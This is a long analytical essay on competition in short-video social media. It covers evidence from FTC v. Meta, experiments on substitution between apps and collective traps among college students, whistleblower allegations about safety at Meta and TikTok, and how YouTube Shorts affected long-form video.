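The control group is the closest example on record of a platform that refuses to copy its rival, because its members had Instagram without short video but could still easily open TikTok. The test therefore supports the second claim about the race, that a platform must copy whatever takes its users' time.

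It can't show what people did less of outside Instagram to make room for Reels. People with Reels spent less time on Instagram's main feed and slightly less on Stories, but the 48% already accounts for those losses, so the added minutes came from outside the app. If those minutes came from TikTok, users were watching about as much short video as before, but Reels changed their days much more if it took time from sleep or friends.

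Facebook might also keep users by offering something its rival lacks, most obviously posts from their friends. In another test, Facebook showed some users 20% more of their friends' content and others 20% less. Time on Facebook barely changed in either case, and Boasberg concluded that people don't especially want more posts from friends. But the change was small. In a feed where friends' posts make up 15% of the total, 20% more brings them to 18%. The test also couldn't show whether people would post more often if Facebook favoured friends' posts for everyone, because changing what selected users saw gave their friends little extra reason to post.

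Meta's loss of revenue also seems to have been temporary. John Hegeman, its chief revenue officer, testified that the company often launches a feature with few advertisements and works out later how to add more. The share of advertisements in Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022, Stories followed the same pattern, and Meta had already begun raising the share on Reels by the time of the trial. This changes the invented example of the race. If short video eventually earns as much per minute as the old format did, two platforms that both switch will earn 55 each, compared with 50 before. Both platforms would then be better off, and only users could lose from the race.

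### How the apps changed, and how much of it was competition

By January 2025, content from friends took up 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram, down from about 22% and 11% two years earlier, based on the declines the court recorded. Over the same two years, the share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram, where Reels now takes up most of people's time. Meta has since used the change in its defence. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes the company as telling an appeals court that friends account for less than 15% of posts in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's.

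The other apps copied one another too. Snapchat added Spotlight, a feed like TikTok's. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all adopted Snapchat's Stories, and YouTube tried them. TikTok added a tab for friends' videos and encouraged users to import their contacts. Mosseri's remark that Instagram and TikTok had met in the middle describes their features better than their use, since the way people spend their time changed more on Meta's apps than on TikTok. TikTok's users spend about 1% of their time in the Friends tab, and an executive estimated that fewer than 10% import their contacts. In one survey, though, 51% said they used TikTok to watch videos that their friends had posted.

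Boasberg gave six causes for the change, four of them largely independent of TikTok: smartphones, better mobile data, better recommenders and stale lists of friends. In his account, these four made room for the fifth cause, TikTok, an app consisting entirely of strangers' videos.

The sixth cause, people's growing reluctance to post in public, is the hardest to separate from the others. Only about one active Facebook user in 20 shares an original post in the feed on a given day, and Mosseri put the figure for Instagram's feed at one in 30 or 40. According to an internal Instagram presentation, the company was "running out" of friends' posts to show. Strangers' videos filled the gap. But Boasberg found that the other five changes had contributed to this reluctance. Someone whose holiday photographs appear between professional entertainers' clips has less reason to post them. Because of this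 feedback, it is impossible to say how much of the change competition caused, though rivalry with TikTok explains why Reels arrived when it did and looks the way it does.

### Where people go when an app costs more or disappears

Boasberg thought the best piece of evidence on substitution was an experiment by the economist John List, one of Meta's expert witnesses. List recruited 6,000 people and recorded how long they spent on each app on their phones for four weeks. He then randomly assigned them to groups and, for another four weeks, paid one group $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, while a control group received a fixed weekly payment. The $4 offer imitated a price increase for a free app, because each hour spent on the app meant giving up $4. The group offered the $4 cut their use by about two-thirds.

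YouTube received more of the freed time than any other app, whether people gave up Facebook or Instagram. But people already watch a lot of YouTube, so some of their spare time would go there whichever app they gave up. List corrected for this by dividing each app's share of the freed time by its share of the person's time before the payments began. If an app had 10% of someone's time before and got 10% of the freed time, its ratio is 1, meaning it received only its usual share. If it got 27%, its ratio is 2.7, which suggests that the person used it specifically as a replacement.

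| Where the time went | Paid to use Facebook less | Paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | n/a |
| Facebook | n/a | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The only other ratio much above 1 was 1.6, for the phone's web browser in the Instagram group. List assigned people at random, so an outside event is unlikely to explain the pattern. The ratios identify the closest replacements, but they don't measure how much time moved. An app with 2% of someone's time and a ratio of 2.7 receives only 5.4% of the time they free up. Boasberg's ruling gives ratios and rankings but not hours, so it doesn't show how much of the freed time went to rival apps and how much people spent away from their phones. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, that split largely determines whether competition makes feeds more or less addictive.

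The highest ratio in the table is for people moving from Facebook to Instagram. Meta owns both, so it gains little by making one more gripping at the other's expense. If the FTC had won and a court had separated them, they would have competed for the same users' time. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, an extra rival makes feeds more addictive when attention is scarce, so breaking up Meta could have worsened the addictiveness that worries critics of short video.

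List's experiment lasted only four weeks. India's 2020 ban on TikTok allowed a longer test, although other things were changing at the same time. List compared India with a "synthetic control", an average of several other countries weighted to match India's use of Meta's apps before the ban. Any gap that opened up afterwards is an estimate of the ban's effect. Within two weeks, Indians were spending over 20% more time on Facebook, while use in the synthetic control fell. After nine months, time on Facebook was up by more than 60% in India and unchanged in the control. Time on Instagram was up by 150% in India and about 25% in the control, so Indians were spending twice as long on Instagram as the comparison predicts.

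The gains lasted and grew, so people were not just filling time until TikTok came back. But India in 2020 may be a poor guide to the United States in 2025. Instagram also introduced Reels in 2020, and the comparison can't separate the effect of losing TikTok from the effect of any difference in how early or how heavily Meta promoted Reels in India.

Outages provide similar tests over a few hours. When Meta's apps failed in October 2021, TikTok gained the largest share of the extra time people spent on other apps, followed by YouTube. Snapchat, which the FTC regarded as Meta's closest competitor, gained less than a third as much as TikTok. Reels was still new, so people had mainly lost access to their friends' posts, and they turned to strangers' videos instead.

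TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, when a ban was about to take effect. During the outage, Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram, depending on the measurement, and 10% or 12% more on Facebook than in the same hours on earlier weekends. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram. YouTube's analysts found that people who tried to open TikTok during the outage and opened another app within five minutes spent more time on Facebook and Instagram than on YouTube. The FTC had classed TikTok and YouTube together as entertainment, which would have made YouTube the natural replacement.

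The court also reported that, among users in general, Facebook gained more time from the shutdown than Instagram did. This is hard to reconcile with the percentages. A 12% rise on Facebook adds more minutes than a 58% rise on Instagram only if people normally spend nearly five times as long on Facebook. Either way, both gained more than YouTube.

Even a large percentage rise in Instagram use can account for only a small part of the time TikTok lost. Suppose people who use both apps spend 60 minutes a day on TikTok and 30 on Instagram. If TikTok disappears and their time on Instagram rises by 60%, Instagram gains 18 minutes, less than a third of the 60 lost. The other 42 could go to YouTube, television or activities offline. People also have little time to change their habits during an outage, and some may have opened Instagram in January to talk about the shutdown.

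Facebook was losing users' time to video before TikTok became important. When YouTube went down for 90 minutes in 2018, time spent on Facebook rose by 7%. Meta's executives had been debating whether to invest more in video, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that this evidence helped convince them to invest billions. These tests all support the first claim about the race, that platforms take time from one another. None of them compares this with the time platforms take from the rest of people's lives.

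### The appeal

The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. In May it argued that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case went to trial. By 27 August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta, the appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument. In October the FTC was still pressing the court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

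The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which wants the appeals court to set the judgment aside, objects that Boasberg let Meta's experiments decide the case. The legal test concerns what people would do if an app became slightly worse, say by 5%, for a long time, whereas an outage makes the app unusable for a few hours. Boasberg acknowledged the mismatch but thought that several imperfect experiments with the same result were convincing enough.

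The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) argues that Boasberg repeated a mistake known as the Cellophane fallacy by measuring how readily people leave Facebook after Meta had, on the FTC's account, already used its monopoly to make Facebook worse. The name comes from a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont had no monopoly in cellophane because buyers could switch to other wrapping materials. But cellophane already cost two to seven times as much as the alternatives. A monopolist raises its price until any further increase would drive too many customers away, so at that price even poor substitutes look like serious competition.

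Boasberg had considered this objection and answered that the fallacy can't explain which apps people choose when they leave, or why they move to Meta's apps when TikTok goes down. He also pointed out that removing every advertisement raised time on Facebook by only 7%, so a few too many advertisements could hardly account for the 17–26% that Facebook lost among people who downloaded TikTok. The professors see the 7% as consistent with monopoly power, because if advertisements reduce use so little, showing a great many of them is profitable for Meta.

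The race to the bottom in short video doesn't depend on whether the FTC or Meta wins this argument. The FTC's main claim is that friends' posts have no good substitute, and it has conceded that Meta's short videos might compete with TikTok and YouTube. If the appeals court reverses the judgment, Meta may turn out to have had a monopoly over friends' posts while competing with TikTok in short video.

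### Safety and the hurry to catch up

In March 2026, Marianna Spring and Mike Radford of the BBC published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders in the social media industry, in an article that MyJoyOnline reprinted. Several said that Meta had accepted more harm to users in order to catch up with TikTok.

Matt Motyl, a senior researcher at Meta until 2023, said that the company launched Reels without sufficient safeguards. He gave the BBC an internal paper that compared comments on Reels with those on Instagram's main feed. Bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent on Reels, hate speech 19%, and violence and incitement 7%. These figures are relative, so if four in a thousand comments on the main feed were bullying or harassment, seven in a thousand would be on Reels.

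The difference may come from the format itself rather than from haste. Reels shows people videos by strangers, and people are often ruder to strangers than to their friends, so a carefully prepared launch might also have produced worse comments than the old feed. In that case, competition would still be partly responsible for the harm, since it led Meta to adopt the format, but hiring more safety staff would have removed only some of it.

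A former senior employee said that Meta assigned 700 staff to expand Reels while refusing safety teams' requests for two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. Motyl said that safety staff could not introduce a protective feature without the agreement of the teams in charge of Reels. He said those teams had a reason to refuse, because "toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic".

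An engineer whom the BBC called Tim made the most specific allegation. His team had been working to reduce "borderline" content, the industry's term for harmful but legal posts, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said that a senior vice-president then decided to stop limiting such posts if users were engaging with them, because Meta was losing to TikTok and Meta's share price was down. Tim said people were looking for another 2% or 3% of revenue for the next quarter.

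Tim's account is the kind of evidence that Harris's argument lacked. It suggests that a company behaved worse because it had a rival. He said Meta dropped a policy that protected users when TikTok began to outcompete the company. But he is one anonymous engineer recalling what managers told him, and a company without rivals might also relax its rules if its share price fell. Figures on how much borderline content Meta's feeds contained before and after the decision would test his account, and Meta is best placed to supply them.

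TikTok insiders made similar complaints. Ruofan Ding, who helped to build its recommender from 2020 to 2024, said that engineers treated each video as just an ID number and trusted other teams to remove harmful ones. As TikTok adjusted its recommender almost weekly to gain market share, Ding noticed more borderline videos reaching people who had been scrolling for a while. A current employee showed the BBC cases in which TikTok had prioritised politicians' complaints over reports of harm to teenagers. The employee said the motive was to avoid regulation and bans, so these cases are weak evidence about competition between platforms.

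Both companies rejected the allegations. Meta said "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is ..." and pointed to its investment in safety and its protections for teenagers. TikTok called the claims "fabricated" and said separate, dedicated teams handle child safety cases. Neither published response gave alternative figures for abusive comments or borderline content.

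### What it means to say the apps improved

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Boasberg found that Meta's apps had "continuously improved". This conflicts less than it seems to with the whistleblowers' accounts, because quality had a narrow meaning in the case. Facebook and Instagram are free, so the FTC could not show that Meta had used a monopoly to raise prices. It argued instead that Meta had made the apps worse while still charging nothing, which has the same effect as a price increase. The question was whether the apps had become worse as products for consumers to choose.

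The FTC cited more advertisements, falling scores in user surveys and fewer posts from friends as signs that Meta's apps had deteriorated. Boasberg answered that the advertisements had become more relevant, that Meta had added many features and spent billions on research, and that users saw fewer posts from friends because their friends had stopped writing them. He didn't believe that people would choose the apps of ten years ago over today's. The FTC did not include abusive comments, lost sleep or regret among its signs of deterioration, and he made no finding about them.

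The drop in Meta's survey scores over the years comes closest to the critics' concerns. Meta regularly asks people whether its apps are good for the world, whether the apps care about their users and how satisfying they are. Boasberg accepted testimony that the answers mostly reflect news coverage. Scores rose when Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they differ widely between countries where the apps are identical. Those are good reasons to distrust the surveys as a measure of the product. But much of Boasberg's case that users want Reels rests on the 48% increase in time on Instagram, which a more compulsive feed could also have produced.

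The FTC offered another interpretation, that people were unhappy with Meta's apps but kept using them because they had nowhere else to go. Boasberg replied that they had alternatives and had been moving to them "in droves". His reply is sound on monopoly but weaker on short video, because he also found that Reels, TikTok's videos and YouTube Shorts are practically identical. People who dislike Facebook can punish Meta by switching to TikTok, but switching doesn't help those who dislike the format itself.

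Boasberg left open the possibility that the apps have improved over the years but are still worse than they would be if Meta faced more competition. He called direct proof of this "elusive". Critics of the race for users' attention suspect that less competition would improve some features of the apps, but neither Meta nor the FTC had any reason to test that idea in court.

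## TikTok and Instagram among US college students: do users want these apps to exist?

People might spend hours on an app that leaves them worse off for reasons other than compulsion. For example, a student may open Instagram every day because everyone else on campus does, yet wish that nobody had it. A test of whether users lose from the race to the bottom must distinguish this student from one who loves the app.

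### Two ways to value a free app

Economists usually value a free app by finding out how much money people would want in exchange for giving it up. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) did this in experiments with 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. Instagram users wanted $91 on average to go without the app for a month. By this method, each of the four platforms is worth between $53 billion and $215 billion a year to its American users.

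The usual method of valuing an app compares using it with being the only person who has left it. Suppose a student's wellbeing, measured in dollars, is −10 when everyone on campus uses an app, including her. If she alone leaves, it falls to −60, because she misses the plans and jokes her friends share there. If nobody had the app, it would be 0. She would want $50 to leave by herself, so the usual method values the app at $50, even though she is $10 worse off than she would be if nobody had it.

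Writing $u$ for her wellbeing, the two values are

$$\text{value of using it} = u(1,X) - u(0,X), \qquad \text{value of its existence} = u(1,X) - u(0,0).$$

The first number in each bracket is 1 if a student uses the app and 0 if she doesn't, and the second is the share of other people who use it. The two values differ only if other people's use affects someone who doesn't use the app. Earlier research mostly assumed that it has no effect, which is reasonable for products such as toasters.

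When the first value is positive and the second is negative, the person is in a collective trap. They use the product because others do, but would prefer that nobody had it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn described this possibility in Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can't* (2023), saying that using the app is painful, but "less painful than being the one who's not using it".

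### Pricing a campus without TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured both values among American college students, using the procedure they had described in a 2024 manuscript with the same title. They recruited students through the survey company College Pulse in the summer of 2023. Their final samples included 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users, 336 students who didn't use TikTok and 25 who didn't use Instagram. The students' average age was 21, and about two-thirds were women.

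The researchers first measured how much each user would need to be paid to leave the app for four weeks while other students stayed on. They offered a sum of up to $200, then lowered the offer if the student accepted or raised it if the student refused, until they knew the student's price to within $20. They also explained that a computer would draw a payment at random, and that a student selected for the study would receive that amount if it exceeded their price. This gives students a reason to answer honestly. A student who needs $50 but holds out for $80 can't raise the payment, and misses a worthwhile deal if the computer draws $60.

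The researchers then described a much larger study, which would go ahead if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at the university. They would offer every participant money to leave, and they expected 90% to comply. Students again stated how much they would need to be paid to leave, this time knowing that most of the others would probably have left too.

In the last step, students put a monetary value on a shutdown for everyone taking part. One student, picked at random, would decide for all of them. The others would receive just enough money to make up for their loss, so the student deciding did not need to worry about harming them. Students first chose between everyone leaving the app for four weeks and everyone staying, with no payment to themselves for either option. If a student chose the shutdown, the researchers added money to the option of everyone staying. The most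 money a student would turn down to keep the shutdown was the amount they were willing to pay for it. A student who decided on a shutdown and then went back to the app early would end it for everyone and receive nothing.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted when the others have also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
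| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would choose the shutdown without payment | 60% | 46% |

These are the published figures, and the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) repeats them. Figures of $59 and $28 for TikTok, from an earlier draft, still appear in some sources, for example *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026).

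The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median TikTok user would pay about $10 for the shutdown, while the median Instagram user would want about $10 to accept it. The average value placed on Instagram is negative because a large minority disliked its existence more intensely than the majority liked it. People who didn't use the apps most wanted them gone. Among TikTok's non-users, 83% would pay for a shutdown, and they offered $65 on average. The usual method leaves non-users out because they have nothing to give up.

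The middle row of the table seems odd, because students would pay to have everyone leave TikTok, themselves included, but would still want $39 to leave if the others were leaving anyway. The averages can be put on one scale by setting the value of a campus without TikTok at $0. The average user is then at −$24 now and would be at −$79 after leaving alone. Someone who stayed while most others left would be at about +$39. Each student therefore does better by staying, whether the others stay (−$24 against −$79) or leave ($39 against $0), yet all of them would be better off if everyone left. The two invented platforms faced the same prisoner's dilemma when they chose whether to switch to short video. This calculation is rough because it combines averages and because some students would have remained on TikTok in the second step.

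An agreement to quit together would therefore be hard to keep, because each student would be tempted to return once the others had gone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students might enjoy being among the few on campus who still know the latest trends. Students might also want the apps for information but dislike interacting with people they know on the apps.

### When people use more than they meant to

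A person with a self-control problem uses an app more than they would have chosen in advance, which can happen even if they have no friends on it. A student who spends exactly the 20 minutes a day on Instagram that she planned does not have this problem, but she may still be in a collective trap. Software that locks her out of Instagram would help if she were overusing it, but it would push a trapped student from −10 towards −60.

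*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured self-control problems in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits for each app. These limits took effect the next day, and participants usually couldn't lift them immediately.

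Although nobody paid them to, 78% of the group set limits that actually cut them off. Someone who always uses an app as much as they intend would have no reason to do this. Use across the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would have given up $4.20 on average to have the limits for three weeks.

The researchers separately paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The lasting drop suggests that use is partly habit, so people who use the apps more one day are likely to use them more the next.

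In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) combined the two results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because the model adds the long-run effect of habit. The model also assumes that the limits eliminated these problems, which probably makes the estimate too low. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

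The 31% is not an estimate for short video. The researchers didn't track TikTok, and they acknowledge that the growth of short video since 2020 may have changed how addictive these apps are.

Bursztyn's team asked college students who used TikTok or Instagram, but would prefer a world without the app, why they still used it. Among TikTok users, 40% mentioned a fear of missing out and 33% mentioned addiction, compared with 76% and 11% of Instagram users. Only 121 TikTok users and 131 Instagram users answered, and people may not know their own reasons. Still, the pattern fits how the apps work. TikTok shows mostly strangers' videos, so its users have less reason to worry about missing friends' posts, and difficulty stopping is a more common reason for staying than it is on Instagram.

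The two problems can also make each other worse. Someone who overuses an app may post and share more, so their friends miss more by staying away. Allcott and his co-authors leave these effects out of their model and note that the effects would increase the total harm.

The researchers estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They point out that people can still benefit from something they overuse, and individual platforms appear to be worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to Americans. But those larger figures come from the usual method, which measures what a platform is worth to one person if they leave and everyone else stays. If many Americans feel as these students do about a shutdown, the figures could be far too high, and they would be much weaker evidence that the benefits exceed the loss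 from overuse.

### How bad leaving alone would really be

In experiments where people quit social media on their own, they have felt slightly better. If the students have judged their situation correctly, such people should feel a good deal worse. Allcott and colleagues report that four weeks without Facebook raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and that a similar index rose by about 0.05 in a later test with Facebook and Instagram. Neither test involved TikTok, and such an index may miss things people value, like knowing what is going on. The students may also have overestimated how left out they would feel.

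Some of their other answers point that way. Among TikTok users who would prefer a world without it, 33% said they would be indifferent to being the only one to leave, and 17% expected to benefit. In a separate ranking of outcomes, a third of TikTok users put leaving alone first, ahead of everyone leaving and nobody leaving. Yet 92% had asked for money to leave alone. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that the ranking had no money at stake and didn't specify that leaving would last four weeks. They also accept that misperceptions may explain part of the fear of exclusion. An exaggerated fear can be as effective as an accurate one at keeping people on an app, but a student could overcome it by leaving alone for a few weeks.

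### Who took part, and what they were imagining

Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part and give the researchers their account names, and those who declined seem to have liked the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who declined would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large share for an app these people use. Some of the refusals fit the idea of a trap, as 41% of those who declined the Instagram study said they didn't want to be without their account while their friends were still on the app.

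All the participants were undergraduates, who live among their friends more than most adults do. In their policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues say that students are heavy users and that the effect probably exists in other groups, though its size may differ. They add that older adults may fear missing out less and use social media more for information and entertainment. The average could therefore be positive outside a campus, particularly for Instagram, where it is only $6 below zero among these students.

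The shutdown was unlikely to happen, since College Pulse had signed up only about 7% of undergraduates at the universities involved and needed two-thirds. No shutdown took place. The researchers admit that their wording came "close to the boundary of deception", but say they saw no other practical way to get prices backed by real money. In the Instagram survey, participants put the chance of recruiting enough students at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no more in favour of Instagram existing. This answers the worry that disbelief distorted the responses, but it doesn't show that people can picture a month in which their whole campus is offline. And because only one student would decide for everyone, participants risked almost nothing by answering carelessly.

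As a check on the method, 272 students went through the same steps for navigation apps such as Google Maps. On average, they placed a clearly positive value on those apps existing, so the procedure doesn't automatically produce negative answers. That value was still lower than the value they placed on using the apps, which suggests that part of the gap for TikTok and Instagram comes from something more general, such as a dislike of big technology companies or of other people staring at their phones.

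The ranking of the two apps depends on the question. Among TikTok users, 60% would choose a four-week campus shutdown, but only 33% would prefer to live in a world without the app. Among Instagram users, the figures are 46% for the shutdown and 57% for a world without the app. Some TikTok users may have wanted a break from an app they would miss if it were gone for good. That can't explain the Instagram result, since more users favoured abolition than the break. The researchers surveyed different students about each app and changed some of the wording between surveys, so comparisons between the apps are not very reliable.

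### Whether short video is to blame

The experiment did not measure how much students would pay to remove short video alone. TikTok consists mostly of short video, but Instagram in 2023 also had Stories, messages and friends' photographs, and fear of missing out was the more common reason for staying there. A direct test would ask students how much they would pay for everyone on their campus to have a version of Instagram with all of those features but no Reels, its short-video feature. If they would pay little, the trap would belong to social media in general, which would fit with Instagram having had millions of users long before it introduced Reels to copy TikTok.

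Short video can still create social pressure, because people talk about what they watch. A revised version of *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the first, adds a March 2026 survey of 601 young TikTok users. In the previous two weeks, 92% had shared TikTok videos with friends, received them or discussed them. Only about 18% gave communication as a reason for using TikTok, compared with 87% who gave entertainment. A student without the app may miss few personal messages but still be left out of conversations about the videos.

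The same team also studied where TikTok users would go if they lost the app. In January 2025, just before TikTok's brief US shutdown, they asked 900 users what they would want in return for giving up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat. On balance, users valued each of these apps more if everyone was losing TikTok than if only they were, because they expected friends and creators to move as well.

In a two-week challenge at the University of Chicago, students agreed to spend no more than an hour a day on TikTok and Instagram combined. The 106 users with usable records cut their time on the two apps by about 32 minutes a day and spent about 27 minutes more on other social apps, such as YouTube and Snapchat. That is 86% of the time they had saved, compared with 9% to 41% in earlier experiments where people gave up one app individually. The students' total phone time rose by about 13 minutes. The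 challenge had no control group, so other events could have affected the numbers. Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, ran the challenge. Bursztyn is Nomo's chief executive, and both he and Gentzkow own shares, so they have a financial interest in the idea that people want to leave together.

A campus without TikTok would still have Reels and YouTube Shorts, and students would probably spend much of the freed time there. Even so, they were willing to pay the $24 for a shutdown, which suggests that they object to something about TikTok that its rivals don't fully reproduce, or that they didn't think about which apps everyone would use instead. They might place a value well above or below $24 on removing short video from every platform at once.

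The experiment identifies a way for platforms to gain users while making people worse off. A company can attract someone by improving its app or by making life without it worse, and the usual measures count both as value. As an example of the second, Bursztyn and colleagues cite TikTok hiding comments from people without an account. Donaldson describes a theoretical study by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton, who argue that platforms can grow by intensifying the competition among users for likes and followers. In their model, a few people who enjoy the attention join first, and their presence makes staying away worse for everyone else.

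More competition between platforms wouldn't necessarily help. In 2024, Bursztyn and his co-authors suggested that antitrust policy might aim for smaller networks, because a smaller network does less harm to people outside it. By 2026 they were more cautious, writing that it wasn't obvious that more separate platforms would reduce the problem. Students who feel obliged to keep up with the current apps could feel obliged to keep up with the new ones too.

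## YouTube Shorts and the depth of what gets made

If creators stop making some kinds of video because short clips pay better, even people who avoid the short-video feeds lose them. YouTube is the best place to look for such a loss because, unlike TikTok, it already had a large stock of long videos when it introduced Shorts in March 2021.

Critics worry about a loss of content depth, meaning how much a video explains or develops its subject. Depth is different from length. A three-hour recording of someone playing a video game may have almost no depth, while a 50-second clip on why bread rises can have some.

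### What channels uploaded after Shorts arrived

Violot, Elmas and colleagues (2024), in *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube*, followed 70,712 channels from January 2021 to December 2022. The channels uploaded 9.9 million Shorts, which could then last up to 60 seconds, and 6.9 million regular videos. Weekly uploads of regular videos stayed roughly constant in total while uploads of Shorts rose until the middle of 2022, so the channels as a group added Shorts to what they were already making.

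The typical channel did cut back on regular videos. With every channel weighted equally, uploads of these videos fell, and among channels older than Shorts, their total running time fell too. Presumably a minority of busy channels kept the overall number up.

It is hard to say how much of this decline Shorts caused. Every channel in the sample had posted at least one Short, so there was no comparison group of channels that had never posted one. Channels also often slow down as they age, even without a new format. One of the researchers worked at Google, which owns YouTube.

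Shorts were most common in light subjects. They made up 77% of comedy uploads, 44% of education and 14% of news and politics. Among regular uploads, the share in education and science held steady, and the share in news and politics grew from early 2022, which suggests that Shorts weren't driving serious subjects out of long video. But these categories are only labels, and a channel could keep posting under "Education" while explaining less.

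In the second half of 2022, the average Short got 5.2 times as many views as the average regular video, and 4.3 times as many in education. These averages mostly reflect hits, since 1% of Shorts got 63% of all Shorts views. The median Short got 1,986 views, while the median regular video of 10 to 30 minutes got about 5,800. If each view of that longer video lasted five minutes, people watched it for 29,000 minutes in total, compared with at most 1,986 minutes for the median Short, since Shorts were limited to one minute, unless people let it loop.

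Rajendran, Creusy and Garnes (2024), in *Shorts on the Rise*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about long videos. All three worked for Upfluence, an influencer-marketing company. They compared long videos that 250 popular creators had published before and after their first Short. The later videos averaged 743,589 fewer views per channel. The drop was statistically significant for the 179 creators who made mostly long videos, but not for the 71 who made mostly Shorts. When creators were grouped by audience size, the drop was significant only for those with more than five million subscribers.

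Older videos have had longer to collect views, and the correction for this was weak. The researchers divided each video's views by its age in days raised to the power 0.05, which assumes that a 2,000-day-old video would have only 16% more views than a 100-day-old one because of its age. If the true advantage is larger, some of the measured loss comes from the method. Creators may also have turned to Shorts because their long videos were already losing viewers, and a comparison without a control group can't rule that out.

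### What YouTube shows, earns and discloses

In January 2026, YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026) reported 200 billion daily views of Shorts. That number can't be compared with views of long videos. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short as soon as playback begins, according to PPC Land's *YouTube cuts Shorts pay for channels under 10M views from February 2027* (2026), so a person who swipes past ten clips in ten seconds adds ten views.

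A test like Meta's, with Shorts withheld from a control group, would show how much they displace viewing of long videos. Without such a test, the evidence here is press reports of what YouTube's staff feared. MIDiA Research's *Cannibalisation is inevitable for YouTube as the attention economy bites* cites reports that, about two years after Shorts launched, staff at strategy meetings discussed the possibility of long videos "dying out".

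YouTube had a financial reason to prevent that, because long videos carried more advertising. When Shorts first drew viewers away, the company's revenue fell because Shorts carried no advertisements, according to Tubefilter (2025). Meta had a similar early experience with Reels, and both losses were temporary. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that Shorts in the United States now earned more per hour watched than traditional advertising within YouTube videos. YouTube therefore no longer loses money in its largest advertising market when an hour of viewing moves to Shorts.

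YouTube also decides how much room each format gets. Net Influencer, a trade publication, reported that the homepage typically offered ten long videos in 2024, six by early 2025 and later only two or three, with Shorts filling most of the remaining space. Some of the shift in viewing may therefore reflect what YouTube shows people rather than what they would have looked for.

### What creators are paid for

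Creators respond to money and exposure, and YouTube distributes both according to engagement. It puts the revenue from advertisements between Shorts into a monthly pool and divides it among creators according to their "engaged views", a separate count that it uses for payments. In the company's hypothetical example, advertisements in one country bring in £100,000, of which £10,000 goes to music rights and £90,000 is allocated to creators. A creator with 1% of the engaged views is allocated £900 and keeps 45% of it, or £405.

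YouTube bases creators' earnings from Shorts on engaged views, regardless of a video's length or depth. A view of a 15-second gag counts the same as a view of a three-minute explanation that may have taken a week to research. A long video can carry several advertisements, so its creator earns more when viewers keep watching, whereas the creator of a Short earns nothing extra after the view is counted.

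YouTube's entry rules, by contrast, favour long videos, which can qualify a channel with much less total viewing time. From February 2027, a new channel will qualify for full advertising revenue with either 20 million views of Shorts in 90 days or 8,000 hours of viewing on long videos in a year. Even at five seconds a view, 20 million views come to almost 28,000 hours.

Creators also earn less from platforms than from sponsorship. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast that sponsored content will supply 59% of American social media creators' revenue in 2026, and platforms 24%. Sponsors may not favour depth either. A hairstylist quoted by Tubefilter (2023) said she was making many advertisements for brands focused on short video, because she could post the same clip on every platform, and that long videos took "so much more time".

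Because Shorts are cheap to make, they can also help long video. An executive at the news publisher NowThis told Marketing Brew that the company tries out concepts as Shorts before paying for a longer series. In the same article, the technology reporter Taylor Lorenz called Shorts an "existential threat" to the business model of some YouTube creators. Both can be right, since a publisher with several sources of income can afford experiments that a creator who depends on advertisements in long videos cannot.

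### A model of quality and selective viewers

*An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when good content can survive. Each of $m$ creators makes one video per period. A careful video costs its creator $c_H$ more than a careless one, but both earn the same amount, $r$, per view. Each of $n$ viewers can watch a fraction $\sigma$ of the videos and gains $b_H$ from a careful one and $b_L$ from a careless one.

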